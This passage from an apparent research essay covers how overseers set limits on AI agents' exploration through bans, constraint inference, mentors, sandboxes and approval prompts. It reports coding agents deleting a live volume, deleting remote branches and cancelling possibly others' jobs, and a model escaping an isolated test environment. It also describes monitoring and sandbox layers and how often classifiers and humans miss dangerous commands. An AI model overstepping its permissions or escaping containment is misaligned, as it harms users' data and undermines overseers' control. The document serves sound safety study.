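The earlier gamble can illustrate how much patience helps. A good option wins 2 points 60% of the time and loses 2 otherwise, while a bad one wins only 40% of the time. Each learner gets up to 100 tries, but an impatient one quits when its total first reaches −2 and a patient one quits when it reaches −10.

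| Learner | Chance of eventually dropping a good option | Average gain from a good option | Average loss from a bad option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 67% | 15 points | 2 points |
| Patient | 13% | 36 points | 10 points |

Patience adds about 21 points when the option is good and subtracts about 8 when it is bad, so patience is worthwhile if more than about 27% of options are good. With only ten tries, the learner has less time to benefit, so patience is worthwhile only if more than about 58% are good.

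The experiments show the same trade-off. Liquin and Gopnik's youngest children learned the most but finished with an average of 8.75 stickers, while the adults averaged 11.16 stars. The game had only 16 trials, which left little time to use what they had learned. In the 2015 bee experiment, which lasted 64 trials before the final test, players with full feedback understood the bees better but did not earn significantly more.

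Getting stuck is harder to justify in longer games. Li and colleagues' players had eight blocks of 16 bees. Someone who fell into the trap in the first block would miss 28 points over the other seven, as many as they would lose from nine stings. A few deliberate tests would have been worthwhile, even for a player who thought the tests would probably fail.

### A ban that nobody tests again

No experiment has tested whether overseers of AI agents fall into such traps, but they plausibly could. Suppose a coding agent takes down a company's live system by deleting a storage volume that was in use, as happened at PocketOS. The overseer might then ban the agent from deleting any volume, including disposable test volumes that it could delete without harm.

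Like the rule against six-legged bees, the ban prevents the harm but also prevents the agent from collecting evidence that the ban is too broad. The agent no longer deletes anything, so its log will contain no harmless deletions. Each month without an incident may make the ban look wiser, although banning only the deletion of live volumes would have prevented the original incident. The log also would not show whether the cloud host had later made deletions reversible.

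The same overseer could be too lenient before an incident and too strict afterwards. A long run of harmless commands encourages them to approve more. After an incident, their new caution will probably fade if they keep approving similar commands, but if they ban those commands, they won't see the harmless results that would make them less cautious.

A broad ban may still be right, because a failed test on a live database could destroy a company's records, while bee players lost only 3 points when stung. But an overseer can usually have the agent try a banned command in an isolated copy of the system, whereas bee players had to risk a sting to learn anything. Denrell's result suggests deciding on the number of tests beforehand. An overseer who plans 50 trial deletions and runs them all will get a fairer estimate of the failure rate than one who stops at the first failure.

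## Specifying a safe boundary in advance

A ban that follows an accident comes too late to prevent it. If an overseer writes the limits in advance, nobody has to suffer the harm in order to learn from it. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

- The overseer knows which hazards the agent could meet.
- The overseer can describe those hazards in terms that apply to the situations the agent will actually face.
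- The overseer sets the limit at the right level, neither too strict nor too loose.
- Therefore, an agent that keeps to the limit can explore without causing unacceptable harm.

Experiments on human exploration give some reason to doubt each premise, although none of them asked people to write limits for an AI agent.

### Knowing the hazards

People learn about hazards partly from experience, which often doesn't include rare ones. If a command does damage once in 1,000 uses, an engineer who has run it 200 times has an 82% chance of never having seen it do damage. But people who have experienced a rare loss may overestimate its probability, as Barron and Yechiam's students did. A list of hazards written from memory is therefore likely to cover past accidents well but miss many unfamiliar hazards.

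Overseers can also consult manuals, incident reports and colleagues, but these help less when the agent can do things that no earlier system could. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers write a safety case before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, one of the most capable models. A safety case is a structured safety argument, already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI accepts that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI, because complex new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

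### Putting the limit into words

Even an overseer who knows a hazard may describe it badly. A ban on deleting storage volumes is too broad, like the rule against six-legged bees. It is also too narrow if the danger is destroying live data, because it lets the agent overwrite a live volume.

Permissions can be just as imprecise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and it tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user asked it to "cancel my job", and it picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

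Auto mode uses a second model, called a classifier, to check risky actions before they happen. The classifier comes with more than 20 rules about what to block, and it treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised unless the user has said otherwise. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and it let through 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%, and newer models may do better.

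In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The overseer therefore has to specify how far each permission extends, as well as list the dangerous actions.

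### Setting the level

Engineers often express a limit as a constraint on an agent's average behaviour. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries*, describe the standard version, called a constrained Markov decision process. The agent looks for the way of acting that will

maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

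E means the expected value, or long-run average, and the totals cover one episode, which is one attempt at the task. If each disaster has a cost of 1, d is the average number of disasters allowed per episode.

Even a small d can permit a lot of harm. With d = 0.01, an agent that runs for 10,000 episodes may cause 100 disasters without exceeding its limit. If taking risks earns more reward, the agent has a reason to go all the way to the limit. The table assumes that it does, and that each episode has at most one disaster, independently of the others.

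| Limit per episode (d) | Expected disasters in 10,000 episodes | Chance of no disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | Practically zero |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 99% |

A limit on the average loss can also allow very large losses. With a limit of $100 per episode, an agent could lose $1 million once in 10,000 episodes if it lost nothing in the others. A limit on conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes, would be stricter. In this example, the worst 1% of episodes would lose an average of $10,000, so a limit of $1,000 on that figure would rule out this behaviour.

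People may find it hard to choose d well. Players in the threshold experiment hardly changed their behaviour as the share of unsafe options rose, though that evidence was weak. Students in Teodorescu and Erev's experiment explored about as often when each new key cost 10 shekels as when it cost 1. Overseers might likewise treat 0.01 and 0.0001 as much the same, since both sound small. Newell advises reporting disasters as totals over a long period, so it may help to write the limit as "100 deleted databases a year" instead of "0.01 per episode". Nobody seems to have tested this on people who set limits for AI.

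A very low limit is also hard to check by watching the agent. An overseer would need to see about 3 million harmless episodes in a row to be reasonably confident that the agent meets a limit of one in a million, so the evidence would have to come mainly from how the system is built.

### Why an agent cannot safely try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that a learner with a strong enough guarantee of success will be destroyed or incapacitated in a dangerous world. This result counts against letting an agent learn for itself which actions are dangerous, which an overseer might prefer because limits are so hard to write.

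The guarantee they studied, asymptotic optimality, is that in every environment a computer program could describe, the agent eventually does as well as is still possible from its current position. This standard is modest in one respect, because an agent stuck in a trap it cannot escape counts as optimal.

The proof depends on showing that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the agent has pressed a button ten times with poor results and never presses it again, although it keeps getting the chance. A second world could be identical up to that point, except that an eleventh press would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it would never press the button in the second world either, and would forever do worse than it could. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers both worlds. The agent must therefore keep pressing the button, and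 the same reasoning applies to any plan it keeps getting the chance to carry out.

If one of those plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the agent's chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. With unlimited attempts, it falls to zero. The agent can avoid destruction only if it stops getting opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities before it could no longer harm itself.

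The theorem assumes that the real world does not offer close to the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring. It applies to any event, not only the agent's destruction. For example, an agent with this guarantee would eventually delete a customer's only records unless that became impossible.

An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. In an example from the same paper, one action always pays 0.5, while another pays nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, if it ever starts paying at all. Rewards count for 10% less with each step of delay. At the start, the agent believes there is a 25% chance that the second action already pays 1. Trying it once is worth at least this much, on a scale where always choosing the first action is worth 0.5:

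0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Trying it again is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent should stop, even though it may be missing something better. One of the researchers recalls facing the same choice as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough but never tested it.

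The result implies that a boundary can be right even if some good options are never tried. A ban is therefore harder to criticise just because nobody retests it, although a safe test that needs few resources would still be worthwhile.

The theorem concerns unlimited time and gives no date for the harm, and today's agents are not guaranteed to become optimal in every possible world, so it does not imply that any particular coding agent is bound to cause a disaster. It also assumes an agent that cannot rule out any world in advance, whereas a real agent can begin with some knowledge of what is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent that leaves exploration to a trusted mentor. An overseer can also supply some knowledge of what is dangerous by judging possible actions before the agent takes them.

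### Judging imagined cases

An overseer who cannot list every hazard may still recognise one when they see it. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) applied this idea in a method called ReQueST. It starts with a model of how the environment works, built from random behaviour or safe demonstrations. It uses this model to generate imagined behaviour, a person scores each step, and a neural network learns to predict the scores. The agent starts acting only once the person is satisfied with the predictions.

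The system looks for imagined behaviour with the most uncertain score, the highest predicted score or the lowest, and for behaviour least like anything it has generated before. High predictions can expose behaviour that the network wrongly scores as good, and low ones help it learn what is unsafe. In a simple navigation task, the resulting agent never entered the trap, even when it started from a different corner than in training.

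DeepMind tested the method with simulated users, so the results are not evidence about human judgement. The method also needs an accurate model of the environment. For a coding agent, that model would have to predict what an unfamiliar command does, which the overseer may not know.

Kazantzidis and colleagues avoided needing such a model by having the agent ask about its next move. The agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal without stepping into water, which was fatal. At the start, it did not know where the danger was. At each step, it could ask a person which of two moves was better. In a second version, the person also warned the agent if either move was fatal. In a third, the agent responded to a warning by asking about other moves from the same square, such as whether going left would have been safe.

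The agent asked less often as it became familiar with a square. Its chance of asking started at 100% and was multiplied by 0.95 after each question there on the cautious setting, or by 0.8 on the relaxed setting. After ten questions, the chance was 60% on the cautious setting and 11% on the relaxed one. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times with a simulated teacher who always answered correctly.

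| What the teacher provides | Runs with a death, cautious setting | Runs with a death, relaxed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 6.1% | 23.5% |
| Preferences and warnings | 3.4% | 17.2% |
| Preferences, warnings and answers about other moves | 2.0% | 9.8% |

By comparison, an ordinary trial-and-error learner died about 16.5 times before finding the best route. Adding warnings reduced deaths on both settings. The questions about other moves clearly helped on the relaxed setting, but on the cautious setting the further improvement could have been due to chance.

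The researchers also recruited 40 people to train a small wheeled robot on a wooden copy of the grid. With practice, training took about four minutes, and the questions about other moves did not noticeably lengthen it. People took about 2.5 seconds to answer one of these questions and 1.2 seconds to say whether either of the two moves offered was dangerous.

However, the researchers state that these experiments are not evidence of safety. They chose simulated runs without any deaths and gave everyone the same ones. They also excluded the two people who made the most mistakes, which was reasonable for measuring training time. But an employer would want to know about those mistakes, because one missed warning could send the agent into the water.

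### Whether imagined cases avoid the errors of experience

Judging imagined cases should reduce some of the errors people make when learning from experience. People easily neglect rare disasters, partly because small samples seldom include them, but ReQueST deliberately searches for bad outcomes. Imagined cases also let an overseer reconsider a banned action without risking another accident. Adults in Liquin and Gopnik's study were much more likely to learn the correct rule when they saw all four types of block, and a well-chosen set of imagined cases could provide similar variety.

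The overseer could still make other errors, because they have to judge each case using what they know, and an imagined case gives no result that could correct a wrong answer. If they mistakenly call a harmless action dangerous, the agent will avoid it and the mistake will last, as in a learning trap. If they call a dangerous action harmless, they will find out only when the agent does harm. In the grid task everyone could see the water, but Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions just because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise it as dangerous.

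Judging many imagined disasters might also lead an overseer to set limits that are too strict, because people tend to give too much weight to rare outcomes they read about. But in Roth and colleagues' pandemic game, most players were not careful even after reading the odds.

It is therefore uncertain whether imagined cases would lead to better limits. To find out, researchers could have some overseers set limits after judging imagined cases and others after reading a log of real ones, then compare how well the two sets of limits worked.

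### Limiting what the agent can reach

A written rule prevents harm only if the agent follows it or something stops the agent in time. Containment instead limits what the agent's actions can affect. A coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, might be allowed to run any command because no command can reach the live system. The overseer has to know what the agent can reach, but does not have to foresee everything it might do.

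The agent at PocketOS seems to have misjudged what it was deleting, so a rule against touching live data might not have stopped it, but removing its access to live storage would have.

Cohen and colleagues compare this approach to raising children. Parents try to make a child's surroundings safe enough that exploring them might lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck. Containment similarly limits the size of a loss, whereas an expected-cost limit controls only the average. Containment can also make bad results reversible, so the agent can learn from them and carry on.

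The main drawback of sandboxing is that agents often need outside access to be useful. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Auto mode is a compromise that lets the agent read files and edit those in its project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the user can review the edits later. Riskier actions, such as running most commands, go to the classifier.

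AI developers face the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes containing models in sandboxes during research. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and isolates them in three layers. A sandbox restricts each model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, and monitoring automatically stops a job if a model reaches the internet.

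OpenAI gave three reasons for keeping research under stricter control than public use. The models have not finished their safety training. Some experiments are unusually large, including one in which 10,000 agents worked together on a famous mathematical problem. Training also involves vast numbers of actions that nobody checks one by one.

OpenAI strengthened its controls after a model escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the escape showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. Just as an overseer can leave a hazard off a list, designers can overlook a way out of a sandbox, and a capable agent may find it.

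Containment also becomes less practical once a model starts doing real work. When OpenAI's employees use a new model, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring at that stage.

Overseers still have to judge risk when they use a sandbox. An overseer who lets an agent run a command on the live system because it worked in a sandbox is assuming that the two systems are alike. Overseers might overestimate the similarity, as players in the first threshold experiment seemed to. Adding real customer data or working credentials would make the sandbox more realistic, but it would also increase the harm the agent could do there.

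## Demonstrating safe exploration

An overseer who cannot state every limit can instead demonstrate careful work and let the agent infer the limits. Suppose an engineer records 20 sessions of storage maintenance, clearing old log files and shrinking test volumes but never deleting a snapshot (a saved copy of a volume). The agent can see that the engineer left snapshots alone, but not why. The engineer may have worried about destroying a customer's only backup, found the deletion screen annoying, kept to a habit from an earlier job, or not known that some old snapshots are safe to delete. The recordings would look the same in every case, but only the danger to backups is a good reason for the agent to avoid deleting snapshots.

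### Inferring limits from behaviour

Constraint inference means working out hidden limits from the behaviour of someone who respects them. Scobee and Sastry set out an approach in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Later work builds on it, including *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), whose title researchers now use as the name for a family of methods.

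The approach starts with a model of the task that contains no hidden limits. The model covers which actions are possible and how much reward each one earns. It assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what earns more. The probability that a demonstrator makes a particular run through the task is then

P(run) = exp(reward of the run) / Z(C)

where C is a set of bans and Z(C) adds up exp(reward) over every run that the bans still allow. A ban makes Z(C) smaller, which makes each remaining run more probable. The best explanation of the demonstrations is therefore the set of bans that removes the most tempting runs without removing any that the demonstrator actually made.

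On its own, this rule would ban everything the demonstrator did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only simple bans, each on a single place, action or feature of the environment. Their algorithm adds one ban at a time, choosing whichever most improves the fit to the demonstrations, and stops when the next ban would improve it by less than a set amount.

The algorithm was tested on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The rewards came from earlier recordings of people crossing the empty floor. The algorithm correctly inferred that something was blocking the middle, but it also marked three squares outside the obstacle as forbidden.

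### Four equally good routes

Suppose an agent watches a demonstrator make five trips to the same destination. Four routes are equally good, but the demonstrator uses only two.

| Routes banned | Probability of each trip | Probability of all five trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/1,024 |
| One unused route | 1/3 | 1/243 |
| Both unused routes | 1/2 | 1/32 |

Banning both unused routes makes the demonstrations 32 times more likely. The two bans improve the fit by 0.29 and 0.41 on Scobee and Sastry's measure, so the algorithm would add both if it used the stopping threshold of 0.1 from their examples.

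Yet the demonstrator may have had no reason to avoid either route. Someone who chose among the four routes at random on each of five trips would leave at least one unused 77% of the time. More demonstrations reduce this problem. In Scobee and Sastry's simulations, the algorithm made fewer mistaken bans when it learned from more demonstrations.

More demonstrations do not help if the demonstrator is timid. If someone sticks to two familiar routes out of four for 20 trips, an observer who assumes random choice among permitted routes would find those trips about a million times more likely if the other two routes were banned than if all four were allowed. The simulated demonstrators had no such habits, because they responded only to the task's rewards and limits.

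The calculation also leaves out timidity. A timid person who is equally likely to take either of two familiar routes would produce the five trips with probability 1/32, the same as someone obeying a ban, so the trips give no reason to prefer one explanation to the other. If timid demonstrators are nine times as common as real hazards, timidity remains nine times as likely as a hazard however many trips the agent watches.

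Newer methods still learn from what the demonstrator passed up. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes one that repeatedly trains an agent to get as much reward as possible within the current limits, then redraws the limits to separate the places the agent visits from those the expert visits. The method therefore tends to treat a place as forbidden if the agent goes there but the expert never does.

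Many earlier methods needed either an exact model of the system or examples of behaviour that might break the limit. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) instead learn a model from safe demonstrations, then use it to generate similar behaviour that would have earned a higher reward. Their method treats this generated behaviour as evidence of a limit, assuming that the expert would otherwise have done it. In simulated robot tasks, this led to safer behaviour than existing methods that learn from fixed data, and nobody had to break a limit to provide examples.

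This method would be less likely to ban the two unused routes, because neither is better than the ones the demonstrator took. But it would probably ban a faster route that the demonstrator was too timid to try. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) try to balance caution against promising behaviour that might include unsafe steps. That could make an agent less timid than its demonstrators, but it could also lead the agent to take some of the risks that the demonstrations should have taught it to avoid.

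### When a demonstrator gets lucky

A demonstrator can also teach an agent that something dangerous is safe. If a shortcut destroys data once in 50 uses, an engineer who takes it five times has a 90% chance of seeing no harm. People who learn from experience tend to choose as if rare harms were less likely than they are, so demonstrations could easily include shortcuts like this.

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can learn a ban only if no demonstration breaks it. If one engineer uses the shortcut harmlessly, the algorithm can't learn to ban it, even if 99 others avoided it. The researchers acknowledged this problem and hoped to allow for bans that people occasionally break.

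Discarding failed recordings makes the problem worse. Scobee and Sastry assume that when actions have random outcomes, the agent never sees runs that end in a violation, because nobody would offer them as demonstrations. If a team selects its recordings this way, the agent will see the shortcut succeed every time, so the team should keep the failures and label them.

Using several demonstrators makes it less likely that a harmless route is banned because nobody used it, but more likely that the recordings include a dangerous shortcut that someone got away with. Suppose each of five demonstrators sticks to two of the four routes, picked at random. Each has a 50% chance of never using a given harmless route, but the chance that all five miss it is only 3%. If each also has a 10% chance of taking a dangerous shortcut and getting away with it, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. An overseer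 could reduce this risk by having someone review the recordings for dangerous steps that happened to turn out well.

### Guessing the demonstrator's attitude to risk

An agent could make better inferences if it knew its demonstrator's tolerance for risk. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends constraint inference to systems in which the same action can have different results. Its algorithm estimates the constraints and the demonstrator's risk tolerance together.

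A wrong estimate of a demonstrator's risk tolerance can badly distort what the agent learns. In the earlier example, an action gained 10 points if it worked and lost 100 if it failed. Ana judged it by its average outcome, while Ben judged it by the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. An agent that sees a demonstrator take or decline this action can draw very different conclusions about how often the action fails, depending on which of these two rules it assumes the demonstrator uses.

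| How the agent thinks the demonstrator judges risk | Failure rate it infers if they decline | Failure rate it infers if they accept |
|---|---|---|
| By the average outcome, like Ana | Above 9.1% | Below 9.1% |
| By the worst 10% of outcomes, like Ben | Above 0.9% | Below 0.9% |

If Ben declines and the agent assumes that he judges risk like Ana, it will conclude that the action fails more than 9% of the time, when the true rate might be 1%. It will then avoid an action that is worth taking on average. If Ana accepts and the agent assumes that she judges risk like Ben, it will conclude that the action fails less than 1% of the time, when the true rate might be as high as 9%.

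As with Shen and Dayan's timid mice, one choice cannot show whether a demonstrator fears bad outcomes or expects them to be common. But the overseer can first learn the demonstrator's attitude to risk by offering some choices with stated odds. The agent can then take that attitude into account when interpreting choices whose odds nobody knows.

Even a good estimate of someone's usual attitude to risk may not apply while they are being recorded. In *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others*, participants first learned how two partners felt about risk, then made gambles that one of the partners supposedly observed. Compared with when nobody was watching, they took the risky gamble less often when the cautious partner was watching and slightly more often when the risk-seeking partner was, though the slight increase could have been chance. An engineer who thinks the safety team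 prefers caution might similarly act more cautiously than usual when recording a session.

### What people learn from watching others

Even a good demonstration can fail, because the learner still has to work out the rule behind it. *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) reports five experiments on learning traps, which are false beliefs that survive because people stop testing them. Trapped players watched a partner, and this helped some of them, but most stayed trapped even after seeing a partner follow the best rule.

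An earlier paper from the same team, *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024), reports three experiments with the cartoon bees. Players first learned alone, and about half settled on a rule that used only one of the two relevant features. They then kept playing and could see a partner's choices, but not whether the partner won or lost points. In the second and third experiments, the partner was a computer program.

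| What trapped players received | Learned the correct rule after a partner with the correct rule | Learned the correct rule after a partner with a different one-feature rule |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's choices | About 33% of 25 players | Under 10% of 24 players |
| The partner's choices and a written description of the rule | 80% of 25 players | Over 30% of 32 players |

None of the trapped players who continued without a partner learned the correct rule in either experiment. The partner with a different one-feature rule approached all the harmless bees that the trapped player was avoiding, so the partner's choices gave the player the evidence they needed. But this partner also avoided bees that the player knew were harmless, which may have made the partner look incompetent. When players could read this partner's rule, more than 15% copied it and moved from one trap to another.

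The main obstacle to adopting a partner's better rule seems to be working out what the rule is, rather than doubting the partner. The team's conference summary, *How does social learning affect trapped learners?* (2025), reports that players who correctly identified the better rule almost always adopted it.

Hayes and colleagues had somewhat better results when players watched two blocks of 16 choices instead of seeing one choice after each of their own. Nearly 40% of trapped players learned the correct rule after watching someone use it, and about 30% did so after watching someone use a different one-feature rule. The researchers suggest that watching many choices in a row makes the rule easier to spot, but they did not compare the two formats directly.

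Players who had not settled on a rule were more likely to copy a bad example. In the first of Hayes and colleagues' experiments, 48% of those who watched someone use a one-feature rule ended up using one themselves. Players who already knew the correct rule ignored the example. A new agent may be more like the undecided players, since it has no experience that would lead it to reject an overly cautious demonstration.

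People may also pay little attention to what others do. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* reports an experiment on the hot stove effect in which other people's choices influenced fewer than 20% of decisions. Most participants still avoided risk, although the majority was smaller than among people who learned alone.

An AI agent may be better or worse than a person at inferring rules, but the jump from about a third to 80% is a reason to add an explanation to each demonstration. The engineer who never deletes snapshots could note whether they are dangerous, irrelevant to the task or unfamiliar. Agents built on language models can read such notes, though none of these experiments tested whether reading them would make the agents safer.

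### How teaching can narrow exploration

Explanations can also discourage people from looking further. In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues summarise a 2011 study by Bonawitz and colleagues. Children explored a toy less after someone told them its function, and were less likely to discover what else it could do. They may have assumed that a helpful adult would have mentioned anything else worth knowing. If so, they drew a conclusion from what the adult left out, as an algorithm does when it treats unused routes as forbidden.

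Derex and colleagues tested whether adults would explore more freely if they could try several solutions and see how well each worked. Their 200 participants adjusted four weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. After choosing an initial design, 160 of them read an earlier player's theory, which was correct, partly correct or misleading. Everyone then had five practice attempts and a final one for a larger reward.

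People who read a theory tried about as many designs as people who didn't, but the theory influenced which designs they tried. At the end, 30% of those who read the misleading theory still gave it as their explanation, while nobody without a theory came up with it after practising. Of those who read the correct theory, 45% gave it as their explanation, compared with 0% of people without a theory.

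So an overseer cannot judge an agent's exploration only by how many actions it tries. An agent could run hundreds of commands and still stay within the few kinds of action that its demonstrator explained. A narrow search does not always lead to worse results, since the misleading theory did not measurably slow people's final wheels. But a demonstrator who wants the agent to search more widely should probably say that the examples are incomplete and name some safe options the agent should test for itself.

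### Mentors who help on request

An engineer who records demonstrations in advance has to guess which situations the agent will find difficult. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut proposes letting the agent ask a mentor to show it what to do when it meets an unfamiliar situation. Cohen and colleagues also suggested relying on a mentor, but Plaut and his collaborators proved how well an agent could do while asking less and less often.

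Plaut illustrates the need for a mentor with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One of two actions leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which without help.

The theorem covers environments in which mistakes can be permanent and the agent cannot start again. The total reward the agent loses, compared with what its mentor would earn, and the number of times it asks for help can both grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of steps. The average loss per step and the rate of asking therefore fall towards zero. For example, if the number of requests were the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million, so its rate of asking would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

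The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation is a good guide to similar ones, and that it can measure similarity perfectly. Plaut calls the second assumption unrealistic. If a coding agent considered two storage volumes almost identical because their names differ by one letter, it would have no reason to ask, even if one held live data.

The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor, so the agent can satisfy it by being as timid as a timid mentor or by taking the same rare but serious risks as a reckless one. Asking for help gives the agent demonstrations in the situations where it needs them, but does not correct the mentor's judgement.

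Experiments suggest that knowing when to ask for help is difficult. Plaut and his collaborators trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. They then let the agent ask for help by handing control to an expert for the rest of the level. Several sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at the start of randomly chosen levels. Two simpler methods did best: asking when the agent was unsure of its next move, and asking with a fixed probability at every step. Asking with a fixed probability worked partly because running to the wall did no harm, so asking late still helped.

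Plaut's second theorem covers an agent that has no mentor and can either act or take a safe fallback action that earns nothing. The agent treats situations close enough to its training as safe to explore, and acts in them unless it has good evidence that acting does worse than the fallback. Outside that range it always takes the fallback, even though acting might sometimes have been worthwhile. The longer the agent is due to run, the wider the range. The agent's average loss compared with the best possible strategy again falls towards zero. But the theorem assumes that rewards never drop suddenly as situations become less familiar, and that assumption could fail for two storage volumes with similar names.

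Language models can sometimes stop themselves if told when to stop. Plaut's team gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with software tools and instructed them to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information. With this instruction, average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The team had not yet tested whether a general instruction to be careful would have worked as well.

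### Training the demonstrators first

If agents copy their mentors' mistakes, it makes sense to improve the mentors' decisions before using them as examples. In *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm to find a good strategy for a risky planning task, then taught people that strategy.

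Participants planned a flight to one of four destinations. Every path to a destination passed through an airport with a 10% chance of losing them 1,500 points. Before setting off, they could spend 10 points to reveal the profit or loss at any airport. Participants who ignored the danger would lose 150 points on average. Those who checked the risky airport, and moved on to the next destination whenever they found the large loss there, would spend only about 11 points on average and almost always avoid the loss.

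The researchers divided 169 people into four groups and tested them all on the same five problems.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Practice without help | −103 |
| Feedback on a smaller version of the task | −108 |
| Demonstrations that never switched destination | −94 |
| Demonstrations that switched after finding a large loss | −27 |

Only the demonstrations that included switching helped. Scores from the other training methods were statistically indistinguishable from those from practice alone. People seem to have needed to see what to do after discovering the danger, which demonstrations in which nothing goes wrong might leave out. An engineer recording demonstrations for an agent could deliberately include a failing test and their response to it.

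Even the best-trained group did much worse than the algorithm, which averaged 51 points across many versions of the task. Consul and colleagues concluded that people had not fully understood the strategy from demonstrations alone. Budiono and colleagues' results suggest that a written explanation might have helped, but the flight experiment did not include one.

The task also involved planning rather than exploring by acting. Revealing an airport took away a few points but could never cause the loss, whereas an engineer may have to run a command to learn what it does. Consul and colleagues did not test whether people trained this way would give an AI agent better demonstrations. Their approach also requires an algorithm that can already find a good strategy, and an overseer is unlikely to have one for an unfamiliar system.

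## Auditing what an agent has tried

Nobody can foresee every situation an agent will meet, so even an agent with sensible limits and good demonstrations will sometimes try something its overseers never considered. Someone therefore has to check its work, by approving actions beforehand, monitoring the agent while it runs, or reviewing the record afterwards.

| Check | Demands on attention | Demands on judgement |
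|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Reading each request properly, even after many harmless ones | Predicting what the action will do |
| Monitoring during a run | Keeping up with the agent | Recognising early signs of trouble and deciding whether to step in |
| Review afterwards | Reading long, technical records | Deciding whether the agent acted sensibly, however things turned out |

Requiring approval is the safest way to prevent an irreversible action, because monitoring may catch it too late and review happens only afterward. Review can still help overseers correct the limits for later runs.

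### How often people stop a dangerous command

The most direct evidence about approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic did not explain how it calculated either number, so the difference may not be a real increase.

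A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If 1 prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. A reviewer who refuses 3% of prompts at random will approve 97%, including 97% of the dangerous ones. To tell good reviewers from bad ones, we need to know which prompts were dangerous.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid participants, hired through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a specially built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

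According to Anthropic's figures, the testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in auto mode, which checks risky actions automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

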